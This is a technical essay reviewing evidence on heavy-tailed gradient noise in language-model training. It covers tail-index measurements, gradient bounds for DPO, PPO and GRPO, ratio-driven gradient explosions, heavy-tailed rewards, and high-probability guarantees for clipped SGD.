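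Şimşekli and colleagues defined the noise as the minibatch gradient minus the full-data gradient, so Xie and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that this earlier work never examined true minibatch noise. The problem was that Şimşekli and colleagues then pooled all the coordinates as if their variances were equal.

The variances are very unequal. Xie and colleagues computed the directions in parameter space along which the gradient varies most and ranked them by variance. For an untrained LeNet on CIFAR-10, the variance of the $k$-th direction fell roughly as $k^{-1.3}$. If that rate held for all 62,006 directions, the top ten would carry about 60% of the total variance. So the low tail indices for image classifiers can come mostly from differences between directions and parameters, with little contribution from extreme minibatches.

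### Attention models and the full-batch test

The case is stronger for language models. Zhang and colleagues compared the pretraining of BERT with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and plotted the norm of the noise in each minibatch at fixed parameters. The norms for ResNet-50 clustered as they would for Gaussian noise, whereas those for BERT had a long right tail. BERT's measured variance also kept rising as more samples were included. Together, these results are direct evidence about noise across minibatches, but they cover only one early language model, and a rising variance curve does not give a tail index.

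Zhang and colleagues thought the heavy tails could explain why Adam clearly beats SGD on attention models, which include BERT and today's language models. Adam, like clipping, limits how far one extreme gradient can move the parameters.

If this explanation is right, Adam's lead over SGD should shrink as batches grow and vanish when every step uses the whole dataset, because a full-data gradient has no minibatch noise. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap Between SGD and Adam* and found that Adam's lead persisted or grew with full batches. They suggest that Adam does well because it resembles sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's slope and moves every parameter by the same amount.

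The result is strong evidence that minibatch noise is not the main cause of Adam's lead on those tasks, but the experiment did not measure the tails. BERT's noise could be as heavy-tailed as Zhang and colleagues found and still have little to do with the gap between optimizers. The experiment also leaves open whether an extreme minibatch can disrupt a run, because full-batch runs don't use minibatches.

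The success of outlier-resistant optimizers on language models is only indirect evidence of heavy-tailed noise, because these optimizers could also do well without it. Sign-based methods are the usual example. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports pretraining runs in which Lion, which uses only signs, was 1.07 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon, which applies a similar operation to whole weight matrices, was 1.32 times as fast.

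### An index inferred from optimizer performance

Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, obtained an index of about 1.5 in this indirect way. They trained Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, from scratch on 1.4 billion tokens of educational web text. They used batches of 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens each and repeated the runs with three seeds.

Their optimizers move each weight matrix by a fixed length at every step, and the experiment varied how that length was measured. It used Schatten norms, which raise a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) to the power $r$, add them up and take the $r$-th root. With $r=2$ this is the ordinary length. In the limit $r=\infty$ the length is the largest singular value, and the optimizer is Muon.

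Their theory assumes that the noise has a bounded moment of order $p$. It suggests that results should improve as $r$ rises to about $p/(p-1)$ and then level off or get worse. The point where improvement stops would therefore reveal $p$:

| $r$ | $p$ if improvement stops here | Final perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40.18 ± 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 34.51 ± 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33.54 ± 0.04 |
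| 8 | 1.14 | 33.02 ± 0.01 |
| ∞ | 1 | 33.34 ± 0.02 |

Hübler and colleagues see a plateau from $r=3$ onwards and call the results consistent with an index of about 1.5. But perplexity kept falling until $r=8$, by more than the reported spread between runs. Placing the start of the plateau at $r=4$ or $r=8$ instead would give an index of 1.33 or 1.14.

A bigger problem is that the Pythia estimate did not use any measurement of gradient noise, so I would not count it as a tail measurement. The shape of the step could matter for reasons unrelated to noise, as the full-batch experiments suggest. Hübler and colleagues separately measured the size of the noise under two norms, but they set $p=1.5$ in advance for that calculation.

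### Noise measured during pretraining

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* also examines the noise itself, using nanoGPT, a small open language model trained on the web-text collection C4 with batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens. Before training, the experimenters picked coordinates at random and plotted each one's noise across minibatches against a Gaussian. The observed curves rose above the straight line that Gaussian noise would have followed.

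The plots are the right kind of evidence because they cover single parameters across minibatches. They show tails heavier than a Gaussian's, but they can't establish a power law, because an exponential or log-normal tail would bend the curve in the same direction. They also cover only a handful of parameters, before any training.

*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports measured tail indices for nanochat, another small open language model, with 287 million parameters and 882 million training tokens. At each of eight checkpoints, the experimenters froze the weights, split 8,192 sequences into 32 minibatches of 256, and computed a tail index for each weight matrix from its pooled noise coordinates.

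Each layer of such a model has attention matrices, which let tokens draw on one another, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP-up matrix widens the token's representation, and the MLP-down matrix narrows it again. The attention matrices had tail indices near 2, the MLP-up matrices were slightly heavier-tailed, and the MLP-down matrices had indices between about 1.18 and 1.27.

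The estimate implying that the MLP-down noise has infinite variance is doubtful because of how the estimator groups the values. An MLP-down matrix in this model has about 2.4 million entries, so 32 minibatches supply about 75 million values. The estimator sums them in blocks of about 8,700 values, roughly the square root of the total. Because the values are ordered by minibatch, nearly every block consists of neighboring entries from one gradient.

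The estimate therefore compares parameters within a gradient and barely registers differences between minibatches. If the noise on one minibatch doubled in every coordinate, its block sums and individual values would both double, the two logarithms in the formula would rise by the same amount, and the index would not change. Subtracting the average gradient complicates this slightly, since each minibatch contributes to that average. The procedure could still miss an extreme minibatch of the sort that the heavy-tail explanation requires.

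Correlated entries might account for the low MLP-down values. In nanochat, the inputs to an MLP-down matrix are never negative, because the preceding function sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. Entries in the same row of the gradient would then tend to share a sign. A sum of numbers with the same sign grows in proportion to how many there are, and the estimator gives an index of 1 for that growth, however heavy the tails are. The inputs to the MLP-up matrices and most of the attention matrices come from a normalization step that keeps both positive and negative values, which would fit their higher indices. Shuffling the entries of the saved gradients before forming the blocks would test this conjecture.

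For comparison, the experimenters in the same paper ran the procedure on CIFARNET, an image classifier with 2 million parameters, using 100 minibatches of 500 images and 20 separately trained copies. The indices fell between about 1.12 and 1.25, as low as those for the MLP-down matrices. But Xie and colleagues found almost no power laws across minibatches in other small image classifiers, so a pooled index of 1.2 is weak evidence of heavy-tailed minibatch noise in a language model.

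### Minibatch errors in LoRA fine-tuning

Sahin and colleagues studied a setting closer to preference fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and a version of the model that accepts images on yes/no questions about medical scans from SLAKE. Both runs used LoRA adapters and lasted 5,000 steps, with minibatches of only four examples. They added a little random noise to the weights after each step but kept it out of the gradients they measured.

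At five points in each run, they froze the weights and computed the gradient over the full training set. They then split the training set into minibatches, 1,239 for OpenBookQA and 420 for SLAKE, and recorded how far each minibatch gradient was from the full one. These distances are noise norms across minibatches at fixed parameters, so they are direct evidence about the first claim in the chain.

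To describe the tail, they fitted the squared norm $R^2$ with the model

$$R^2=a+cS_\beta,\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where $S_\beta$ is a positive stable variable with tail index $\beta$, and $a$ and $c$ set its location and scale. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Squaring a quantity halves its tail index, so the norm itself has index $2\beta$:

| Training step | OpenBookQA: $\beta$ | OpenBookQA: index of the norm | SLAKE: $\beta$ | SLAKE: index of the norm |
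|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.287 | 0.57 |
| 1,250 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.578 | 1.16 |
| 3,750 | 0.607 | 1.21 | 0.730 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.837 | 1.67 | 0.972 | 1.94 |

These would be very heavy tails, but the search allowed $\beta$ only between 0.2 and 0.98, which limits the index of the norm to between 0.4 and 1.96. Every value in that range implies infinite variance, so the experiment did not test whether the variance is infinite. Four of the ten fits ended at the lower limit, and the last SLAKE fit came close to the upper one.

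The method also relies largely on the bulk of the data to estimate $\beta$, although a tail index should come from the most extreme values. It matches a histogram with 80 bars and gives extra weight to the tallest bar.

For OpenBookQA at step 2,500, the fitted values were $\beta=0.2$, $a\approx0.073$ and $c\approx1.33$. For large $s$, the chance that $S_\beta$ exceeds $s$ is about $s^{-\beta}/\Gamma(1-\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The fitted model therefore implies that about 0.9% of minibatches, or 11 of the 1,239, have an error norm above 100,000, while the smallest possible norm is about 0.27. The published comparison can't test this prediction because it discards simulated values outside the range of the plotted data.

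The low values also conflict with the theory in the same paper, which requires the noise to have a finite moment of some order above 1.

I think the histograms support the weaker claim that the minibatch errors have a long right tail. The tails may also get lighter during training, since the fitted tails were lighter in the second half of both runs, but the fitting problems make the size of the change uncertain.

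A separate measurement is more reliable because it doesn't require a tail model. Sahin and colleagues chose 50 checkpoints in each run and, at each checkpoint, averaged the error norms of random minibatches. This average was larger at checkpoints farther from the final weights, and the farthest checkpoints came within the first three updates. So the typical noise was larger near the start of these runs, which is another reason not to pool gradient norms from a whole run.

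### The measurement that preference fine-tuning needs

None of these experiments used a preference loss or sampled responses for reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues measured PPO gradients, but for individual examples in simulated control tasks.

Results from pretraining may not carry over to DPO. A nanochat minibatch in the noise measurement averaged the loss over about 524,000 tokens, whereas a DPO minibatch of 128 pairs averages it over only 128 comparisons. An unusual example has more influence on an average of fewer terms. The LoRA experiments used even smaller minibatches, but they trained the model to pick the right answer from a fixed list.

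The direct test is fairly simple for DPO because the dataset is finite. An experimenter could freeze the policy at several checkpoints and compute the gradient of every preference pair separately. This would give the complete distribution of single-pair gradients at each checkpoint, so no tail index would have to be estimated. A useful measure would be the share of total variance that comes from, for example, the most extreme 1% of pairs. Each checkpoint would take at least as much computation as one training pass over the dataset.

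The experimenter could then draw many minibatches at the batch size used in training and record the error norm of each before clipping. Repeating this with larger batches would show whether the typical error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size or more slowly.

PPO and GRPO are harder to test because nobody can compute their full-data gradient exactly. An experimenter would have to estimate it by sampling a huge number of responses from a frozen policy, then compare the gradients of fresh minibatches with that estimate. If the sample missed a rare response with a very large gradient, the estimate would be wrong too.

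## Where extreme gradients come from in DPO, PPO and GRPO

Even without those measurements, we can use the loss functions to narrow down where an extreme gradient could come from. Each gradient is a product of a few factors, so we can check which ones have an upper limit. In DPO, the factors that depend on the labels and the token probabilities all do. In PPO and GRPO, the importance ratio is a factor with no upper limit when a token's advantage is negative.

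### DPO caps the weight of every pair

Let $m=h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the margin by which the policy favors the preferred response, relative to the reference model. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the frozen reference model contributes no gradient, so

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

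The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the weight of the pair, and it lies between 0 and $\beta$. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) proves this bound for a more general family of losses. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $m=0$ and every pair has weight $\beta/2$, half the maximum.

The factor in brackets is a difference of two sums over tokens. At each position, the model computes a logit (a raw score) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities $p$. If the response contains token $a$ at that position, the gradient of $\log p_a$ with respect to the logits is $e_a-p$, where $e_a$ is 1 for token $a$ and 0 for all others. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, use the same vector in their analysis of GRPO. Its length has a simple limit:

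$$\|e_a-p\|^2=(1-p_a)^2+\sum_{j\ne a}p_j^2\;\le\;2(1-p_a)^2$$

The inequality holds because the other probabilities add up to $1-p_a$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-p_a)^2$. A token's gradient at the logits therefore has a norm of at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.99, the limit is 0.014. The loss on a single token, $-\log p_a$, is unbounded. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, the loss is about 21, but the gradient norm is still at most 1.41.

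The network's Jacobian describes how the logits respond to small changes in the parameters, and it converts a gradient at the logits into a gradient for the parameters. If $K$ is the most that it can stretch a vector at any position, and the two responses have $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\ell\|\le\sqrt2\,\beta\,K\,(T_w+T_l)$$

An unusually large DPO gradient must therefore come from long responses, a large Jacobian, or a pair whose weight is near its maximum.

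The limit on a pair's gradient grows with the number of tokens in its two responses. With $\beta=0.1$, it is $141K$ for 1,000 tokens and $1{,}410K$ for 10,000. Real gradients are usually well below the limit, because many tokens are easy to predict and token gradients can point in different directions. If both responses open with the same words, the gradients from those words cancel exactly. Some recipes divide each log-ratio by the response's length, which makes the limit the same for every pair. With $\beta=5$, as in Olmo 3, that limit is $14.1K$.

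**The Jacobian.** The DPO loss places no limit on $K$, which depends on the weights and the input. Miao and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the ratio between the squared gradient norm of one weight matrix inside the network and that of the output layer, which produces the logits. They used Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models with 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. For an improbable token, the limit was below 0.1 at the median and below 0.5 at the 95th percentile. It stayed stable during reinforcement learning, even when a run began to fail. This is some evidence against sudden jumps in the Jacobian, although it comes from reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The limit also applies to only one matrix at a time, and a large model has hundreds.

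**Mislabeled pairs.** DPO's gradient weight is largest when the policy strongly favors the response that the label rejects. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that wrong labels cause this, and they cite studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be noisy. They propose a weight that falls again once the policy and the label disagree by a large amount.

Mislabeled pairs can still become outliers relative to the rest, even though each pair's weight is capped at $\beta$. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and the policy has learned to separate the better response from the worse one by $\beta m=5$. A correctly labeled pair then has a weight of $0.0067\beta$, while a mislabeled pair has $0.993\beta$, or 148 times as much. The 1% of wrong labels would account for 60% of the total weight. Because Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, a mislabeled pair could have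 a large effect on the parameters even if its gradient is too small to trigger clipping. The example assumes that the policy has not memorized the wrong labels, since memorizing them would shrink their weights too.

The reward-model loss has a similar gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi\ell_R=-\,\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l)-r_\phi(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

Its pair weight lies between 0 and 1, and mislabeled pairs again get the largest weights. Each response has a single score, so the gradient contains no sum over token log-probabilities.

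Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, see a bigger difference between the reward-model and DPO losses. In the reward-model loss, the derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal in size. In DPO, the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times as large as the one for the preferred response. This ratio is very large when the rejected response has become very unlikely.

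This does not make the parameter gradient enormous, because a change in the parameters moves a tiny probability only by a tiny amount, and the two effects cancel. DPO's two derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are also equal in size.

### A stress test with inverted labels

Rho tested what happens when the pair weight loses its cap. His method, Margin Adaptive DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by an extra weight that depends on a separately trained reward model. If $r$ is the reward model's margin in favor of the labeled winner, the extra weight is

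$$w(r)=\frac{\sigma(c\,r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear-cut ones. This gives close pairs more influence and easy pairs less. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, however, $r$ is very negative and the weight grows exponentially. With $c=0$ and $r=-12$, it would be about 81,000. The full method avoids this by setting the weight to 1 whenever the disagreement passes a threshold.

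Rho took Reddit posts with pairs of human-rated summaries and inverted the labels on 30% of the training pairs, choosing pairs with a large reward margin. He then trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any gradient clipping. When he removed the method's threshold, the gradient norm spiked by orders of magnitude. With plain DPO and with the full method, the gradients stayed bounded and stable.

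The result agrees with the algebra. A very wrong label can't make a plain DPO gradient explode, but it can if a modified loss removes the limit on the weight. The test is weaker evidence about the tails of ordinary DPO noise, because wrong labels weren't rare in it. With 30% of the labels inverted, they would appear in almost every minibatch of ordinary size. A DPO run can also degrade without any extreme gradient.

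### PPO gradients in simulated robots

In the most detailed study of PPO's gradients, Garg and colleagues trained PPO on eight robot control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and averaged their estimates over 30 seeds. At selected steps they froze the policy and the value model, saved the gradient of each of the 64 examples in a minibatch, and calculated the kurtosis of the 64 gradient norms. They plotted the fourth root of the kurtosis, which is about 1.3 for a Gaussian.

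The first gradient step on a fresh batch shows the effect of the advantages alone, because the policy has not changed yet and every importance ratio is 1. At these steps, kurtosis rose during training for both the policy and the value model. When Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, the rise disappeared. The outliers were mostly negative advantages, while positive advantages stayed light-tailed. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the value model overestimating returns in states where the action then turned out badly.

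Importance ratios contribute to extreme gradients in later steps on the same batch. Garg and colleagues removed PPO's clipping and followed 320 gradient steps on one fixed batch, at three stages of training. The kurtosis of both the policy's gradients and the ratios rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. Dividing each gradient by its ratio removed the increase in gradient kurtosis, which was strongest early in training.

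A formula explains why the ratios can have a power-law tail in robot control. The policy there typically draws each action from a Gaussian. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{old}}$, and the new one has mean 0 and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{new}}$. For an action $x$ drawn from the old policy, the ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\exp\left[\frac{x^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}\right)\right]$$

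The ratio grows exponentially in $x^2$, while the probability of drawing such an $x$ falls exponentially in $x^2$. Together they give a power law with tail index

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

If the new standard deviation is 1.1 times the old one, the index is $1.21/0.21\approx5.8$, so the ratio has finite variance and kurtosis. The variance becomes infinite once the new standard deviation reaches $\sqrt2$ times the old one. At 1.5 times, for example, the index is only $2.25/1.25=1.8$. If the new policy is narrower than the old one, the ratio has an upper limit and no heavy tail. If only the mean moves, the ratio is log-normal, so all its moments are finite.

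Garg and colleagues also tested whether the outliers hurt learning. When they limited the negative advantages, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. But they tuned the limit separately for each task, which would favor the modified version. In another experiment, they raised the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20 and then 30, again without clipping. The kurtosis of the ratios rose, rewards fell and training became unstable. More passes also make the data more outdated, which could hurt learning even without outliers, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

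Their last experiment replaced clipping with an estimator that resists outliers. It splits a minibatch into blocks, averages the gradients within each block, and takes the geometric median of these averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. If one extreme example spoils one block out of eight, the geometric median stays close to the other seven averages.

On seven of the eight tasks, PPO with this estimator and no clipping clearly outperformed PPO with neither the estimator nor clipping, and it came close to standard PPO. Garg and colleagues conclude that clipping works mainly by countering heavy tails. Their result supports that view for these tasks, though two methods can perform similarly well for different reasons. Adding PPO's usual clips one at a time removed much of the kurtosis that came from reusing a batch but left the outlying advantages in place.

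These findings only partly apply to language models. A language model picks from a finite vocabulary, so the Gaussian formula does not apply to its tokens. Developers also commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch rather than 320, so the ratios have less time to drift. The outlying advantages are a more plausible concern because PPO for language models also relies on a learned value model.

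### GRPO caps the advantage but not the ratio

GRPO has no value model, and its group normalization limits the advantage. With one success among $G$ responses, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The successful response therefore gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

In GRPO, a response's normalized advantage in a group of 16 cannot exceed 3.87, whatever the rewards. A response that earned a reward of a million while the other 15 earned zero would still have an advantage of 3.87.

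Normalization can also make the gradient noisier. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) sampled four responses per prompt and found that, early in GRPO training on mathematics problems, this happened for 43% of prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and 97% with DeepSeek-7B, which could solve few of the problems. With 64 prompts per step, about two would supply DeepSeek-7B's whole gradient. Averaging over so few prompts makes the gradient noisy, but it does not make the noise heavy-tailed.

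The importance ratio is the remaining factor. If clipping does not remove a token, its gradient at the logits is

$$\rho_t\,A_t\,(e_{y_t}-p)$$

The vector in parentheses has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$, and the advantage is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ in absolute value. The table shows $|\rho_tA_t|$ after PPO's clip when the advantage is 1 or −1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The last column adds a second clip, which removes tokens with a negative advantage once their ratio exceeds 2.

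| Importance ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Negative advantage, second clip at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

PPO's objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. When a token has a negative advantage and a large ratio, the unclipped term is smaller, so the loss has no upper limit without a second clip.

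Miao and colleagues derive a limit for the output layer that shows the role of the ratio. Inserting the bounds above into their result gives

$$\|G_{\text{out}}\|\le\sqrt{2(G-1)}\;H\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_{t}\rho_t^2}$$

where $G_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer's gradient over the $T$ tokens in a batch, and $H$ is the largest norm of the vectors entering that layer. A normalization step keeps those vectors at a fairly steady size. An extreme gradient in the output layer therefore requires extreme ratios.

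Improbable tokens are the most likely to have extreme ratios. The ratio divides a token's new probability by its old one, so when the old probability is small, a small absolute change can multiply the ratio many times. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that, after a small update, the standard deviation of the ratio is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's old probability. The ratio of a token with probability 0.01 would then vary about 99 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.99. Measured ratios fit this relationship closely.

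The same paper argues that clipping removes more and more of these improbable tokens as developers take more steps per batch. It assumes that a token's ratio rises above 1 only when its advantage is positive, as it would if every update moved each token in the intended direction. That assumption excludes the dangerous combination of a negative advantage and a large ratio, which numerical errors can produce because their direction need not match the sign of the advantage.

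### Gradient norms up to $10^{11}$

Kulkarni and colleagues encountered this case in experiments, published in October 2026, that compared GRPO with a gradient-free search method for training TinyLoRA adapters. TinyLoRA changes a model through a handful of trainable numbers, which in their version are shared by every adapted weight matrix. They took one gradient step per batch, rewarded each response with 1 or 0, and clipped the gradient norm at 1.

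In a few runs on base models (models without instruction tuning), the gradient norm before clipping jumped to between 100 and $10^{11}$. The reward then fell to zero and did not recover. In a Qwen2.5-7B run with 64 trainable parameters, the training reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01. In a Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with 16 trainable parameters, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 82% to 40%.

With one step per batch, every ratio should have been exactly 1. But the software computed the old probabilities in a separate bfloat16 pass, and the two calculations disagreed. The difference in log-probability could reach several nats on improbable tokens, and a difference of 5 nats gives a ratio of e^5, or about 148. If such a token had a negative advantage, it could dominate the gradient of the whole batch.

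Clipping the gradient norm did not prevent the damage, because numerical error still mostly determined the step's direction. The trainable parameters are shared, so the step changed every adapted matrix. The damaged model soon wrote responses that exceeded the length limit, so they all received zero reward. Because the rewards within each group were equal, the advantages were also zero, and GRPO had no signal to repair the model.

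When Kulkarni and colleagues added the second clip, the largest gradient norm in these runs stayed below 5. This is strong evidence that tokens with a negative advantage and a large ratio caused the explosions, because the clip affects only those tokens. The ratio alone does not fully explain the size of the explosions, since a jump from 5 to $10^{11}$ would require a difference of about 24 nats, which is more than "several". The errors may have grown after the first bad step damaged the model, or the shared parameters may have amplified them.

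In these runs, an extreme gradient clearly led to a collapse, but the setup was unusual. Ordinary LoRA adapters and instruction-tuned models never had the problem in the same experiments. Other reports of collapse from numerical mismatch involve more conventional training.

### Ratios over whole responses

Standard PPO and GRPO give each token its own ratio, which corrects for the change in that token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of all its token ratios, so small errors accumulate.

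Suppose each token's log-ratio has independent noise with a standard deviation of $s=0.01$, so a typical ratio is off by 1%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* models single-token ratios as log-normal with a mean of 1, and the same model works for the product. Over $T$ tokens, the variance of the log-ratio is $Ts^2$, and the variance of the ratio itself is

$$e^{Ts^2}-1$$

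| Response length | Variance of the log-ratio | Variance of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 1.7 |
| 40,000 tokens | 4 | 54 |

At 40,000 tokens, the median ratio is 0.14, but one response in a thousand has a ratio above 65. In a batch of 256 responses this long, the weighted average would be about as precise as an unweighted average of five. Doubling the noise per token has the same effect as making responses four times longer. If the errors within a response tend to have the same sign, the variance grows even faster.

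These ratios are log-normal, so they are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they could be just as disruptive. Taking the $T$-th root of the product gives an average ratio per token and removes the growth with length, but this average no longer corrects exactly for the change in the policy.

### Heavy-tailed rewards are a separate problem

Some work on heavy tails in RLHF is about the distribution of reward scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, list reward scores and gradient noise as separate places where heavy tails appear. They use the term loosely. Their condition is

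$$\Pr(|X|\ge t)\le 2\,e^{-(t/K)^{\theta}}$$

where $K$ here sets the scale, and they call the tail heavy when $\theta$ is below 1. Every moment is finite under this condition, so it excludes power laws.

Their concern is that the KL penalty may fail to keep the policy close to the reference model in any useful sense. A power-law reward makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which gives the reward a finite variance. Responses scoring above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. If the policy raises that probability to 0.001 and otherwise stays the same, its average reward rises by at least 1,000. The KL divergence is only about

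$$0.001\times\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-18}}-0.001\approx0.034$$

At any ordinary value of $\beta$, the penalty is negligible compared with the gain. If the high scores are reward model errors, the policy has learned to exploit them while staying close to the reference model by this measure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose using Rényi divergences instead, which are more sensitive to large probability ratios. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 27.6. They prove that such penalties limit how much reward the policy can gain from rare responses.

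This failure does not depend on sampling noise, because the exploitative policy scores better on the objective itself and even an exact full-data gradient could lead toward it. Heavy-tailed rewards can also make the gradient noise heavy-tailed if the extreme scores carry through to the advantages. GRPO's normalization prevents that, but it almost erases the differences among the other responses in the group. In the TinyLoRA runs, the gradient norms reached $10^{11}$ even though every reward was 0 or 1.

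## What optimization theory guarantees about a single run

In the TinyLoRA experiments, a few runs collapsed while others using the same method trained normally, so an average over all of them would describe neither group. Many theorems about training under heavy-tailed noise bound an average over runs. Others give bounds that hold for a single run with a stated probability, but the available proofs of these for Adam and AdaGrad require gradient clipping.

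### Expected and high-probability bounds

The error of a run, such as its training loss above the minimum, is random because the minibatches are. An expected bound limits the average error over all possible runs. A high-probability bound limits the error of a single run, except with a small failure probability $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr(\text{error}\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$$

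Markov's inequality turns a bound on the expected error into a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, but the resulting bound is weak. The chance that the error exceeds $t$ is at most the expected error divided by $t$, so if the expected error is 0.01, we can be 99% confident only that a run's error is below 1. The average alone can't guarantee more, since 99 runs with zero error and one with an error of 1 also average 0.01. If the bound instead grew in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, then 99% confidence would multiply 0.01 by $\ln 100\approx4.6$ and give an error below about 0.05.

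Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024), in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*, express the same penalty for high confidence in training steps. Using Markov's inequality to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ requires an expected error of at most $\varepsilon\delta$. If the expected error falls as $K^{-1/2}$ over $K$ steps, 99% confidence takes 10,000 times as many steps as reaching an expected error of $\varepsilon$.

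An average can also make training look worse than it usually is. Zhang and colleagues consider SGD on the loss $x^2/2$, with gradient noise $\xi_k$ of infinite variance. Each step gives $x_{k+1}=(1-\eta)x_k-\eta\xi_k$, so the expected squared gradient is infinite from the first step onward, for any positive learning rate fixed in advance. Rare runs alone can make this average infinite, so most runs could still stay close to the minimum.

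### How clipping trades bias for tail control

Clipping limits the effect of any one minibatch, but it also changes the average gradient. Suppose 99% of minibatches give a parameter a gradient of −0.1 and 1% give +20. The average is about +0.10, so training should lower the parameter. Clipping at 1 turns the +20 into +1, which makes the average −0.09, and training raises the parameter. With small steps, nearly every clipped run would drift in this wrong direction, so similar results across runs would not rule out the error.

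Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, quantify the trade. Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient after clipping at threshold $c$, and suppose that the noise meets the earlier condition $\mathbb{E}\|\xi\|^p\le\sigma^p$. If the full-data gradient is no longer than $c/2$, then

$$\|\mathbb{E}\tilde g-\nabla L\|\le\frac{\sigma^p}{c^{\,p-1}},\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\tilde g-\nabla L\|^2\le 1.5\,\sigma^p c^{\,2-p}$$

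The first expression bounds the bias and the second bounds the mean squared error. At $p=1.5$, quadrupling the threshold halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the squared error. The clipped gradient is also always within $2c$ of its mean. A sum of many such bounded terms is exponentially unlikely to deviate far from its mean, so the failure probability can enter through a logarithm.

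For smooth convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), Nekrasova and colleagues prove a high-probability bound for clipped SGD of order $K^{-(p-1)/p}$ after $K$ steps, or $K^{-1/3}$ at $p=1.5$. For 10,000 steps at $p=1.5$, cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand raises the main noise term by about 9%. The same cut would make a bound obtained through Markov's inequality 100 times larger.

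To get this rate, the threshold has to grow with the length of the run, roughly as $K^{1/p}$, because more steps average out the remaining noise but don't reduce the bias. Fine-tuning recipes commonly use a constant threshold such as 1.0. Nekrasova and colleagues show that a constant threshold leaves an error floor proportional to $\sigma^p/c^{p-1}$ when $c$ is at least $\sigma$, and that extra steps cannot remove it. They also construct problems where clipped SGD cannot get below such a floor with any step sizes fixed in advance. These problems use lopsided noise, much like the example with −0.1 and +20.

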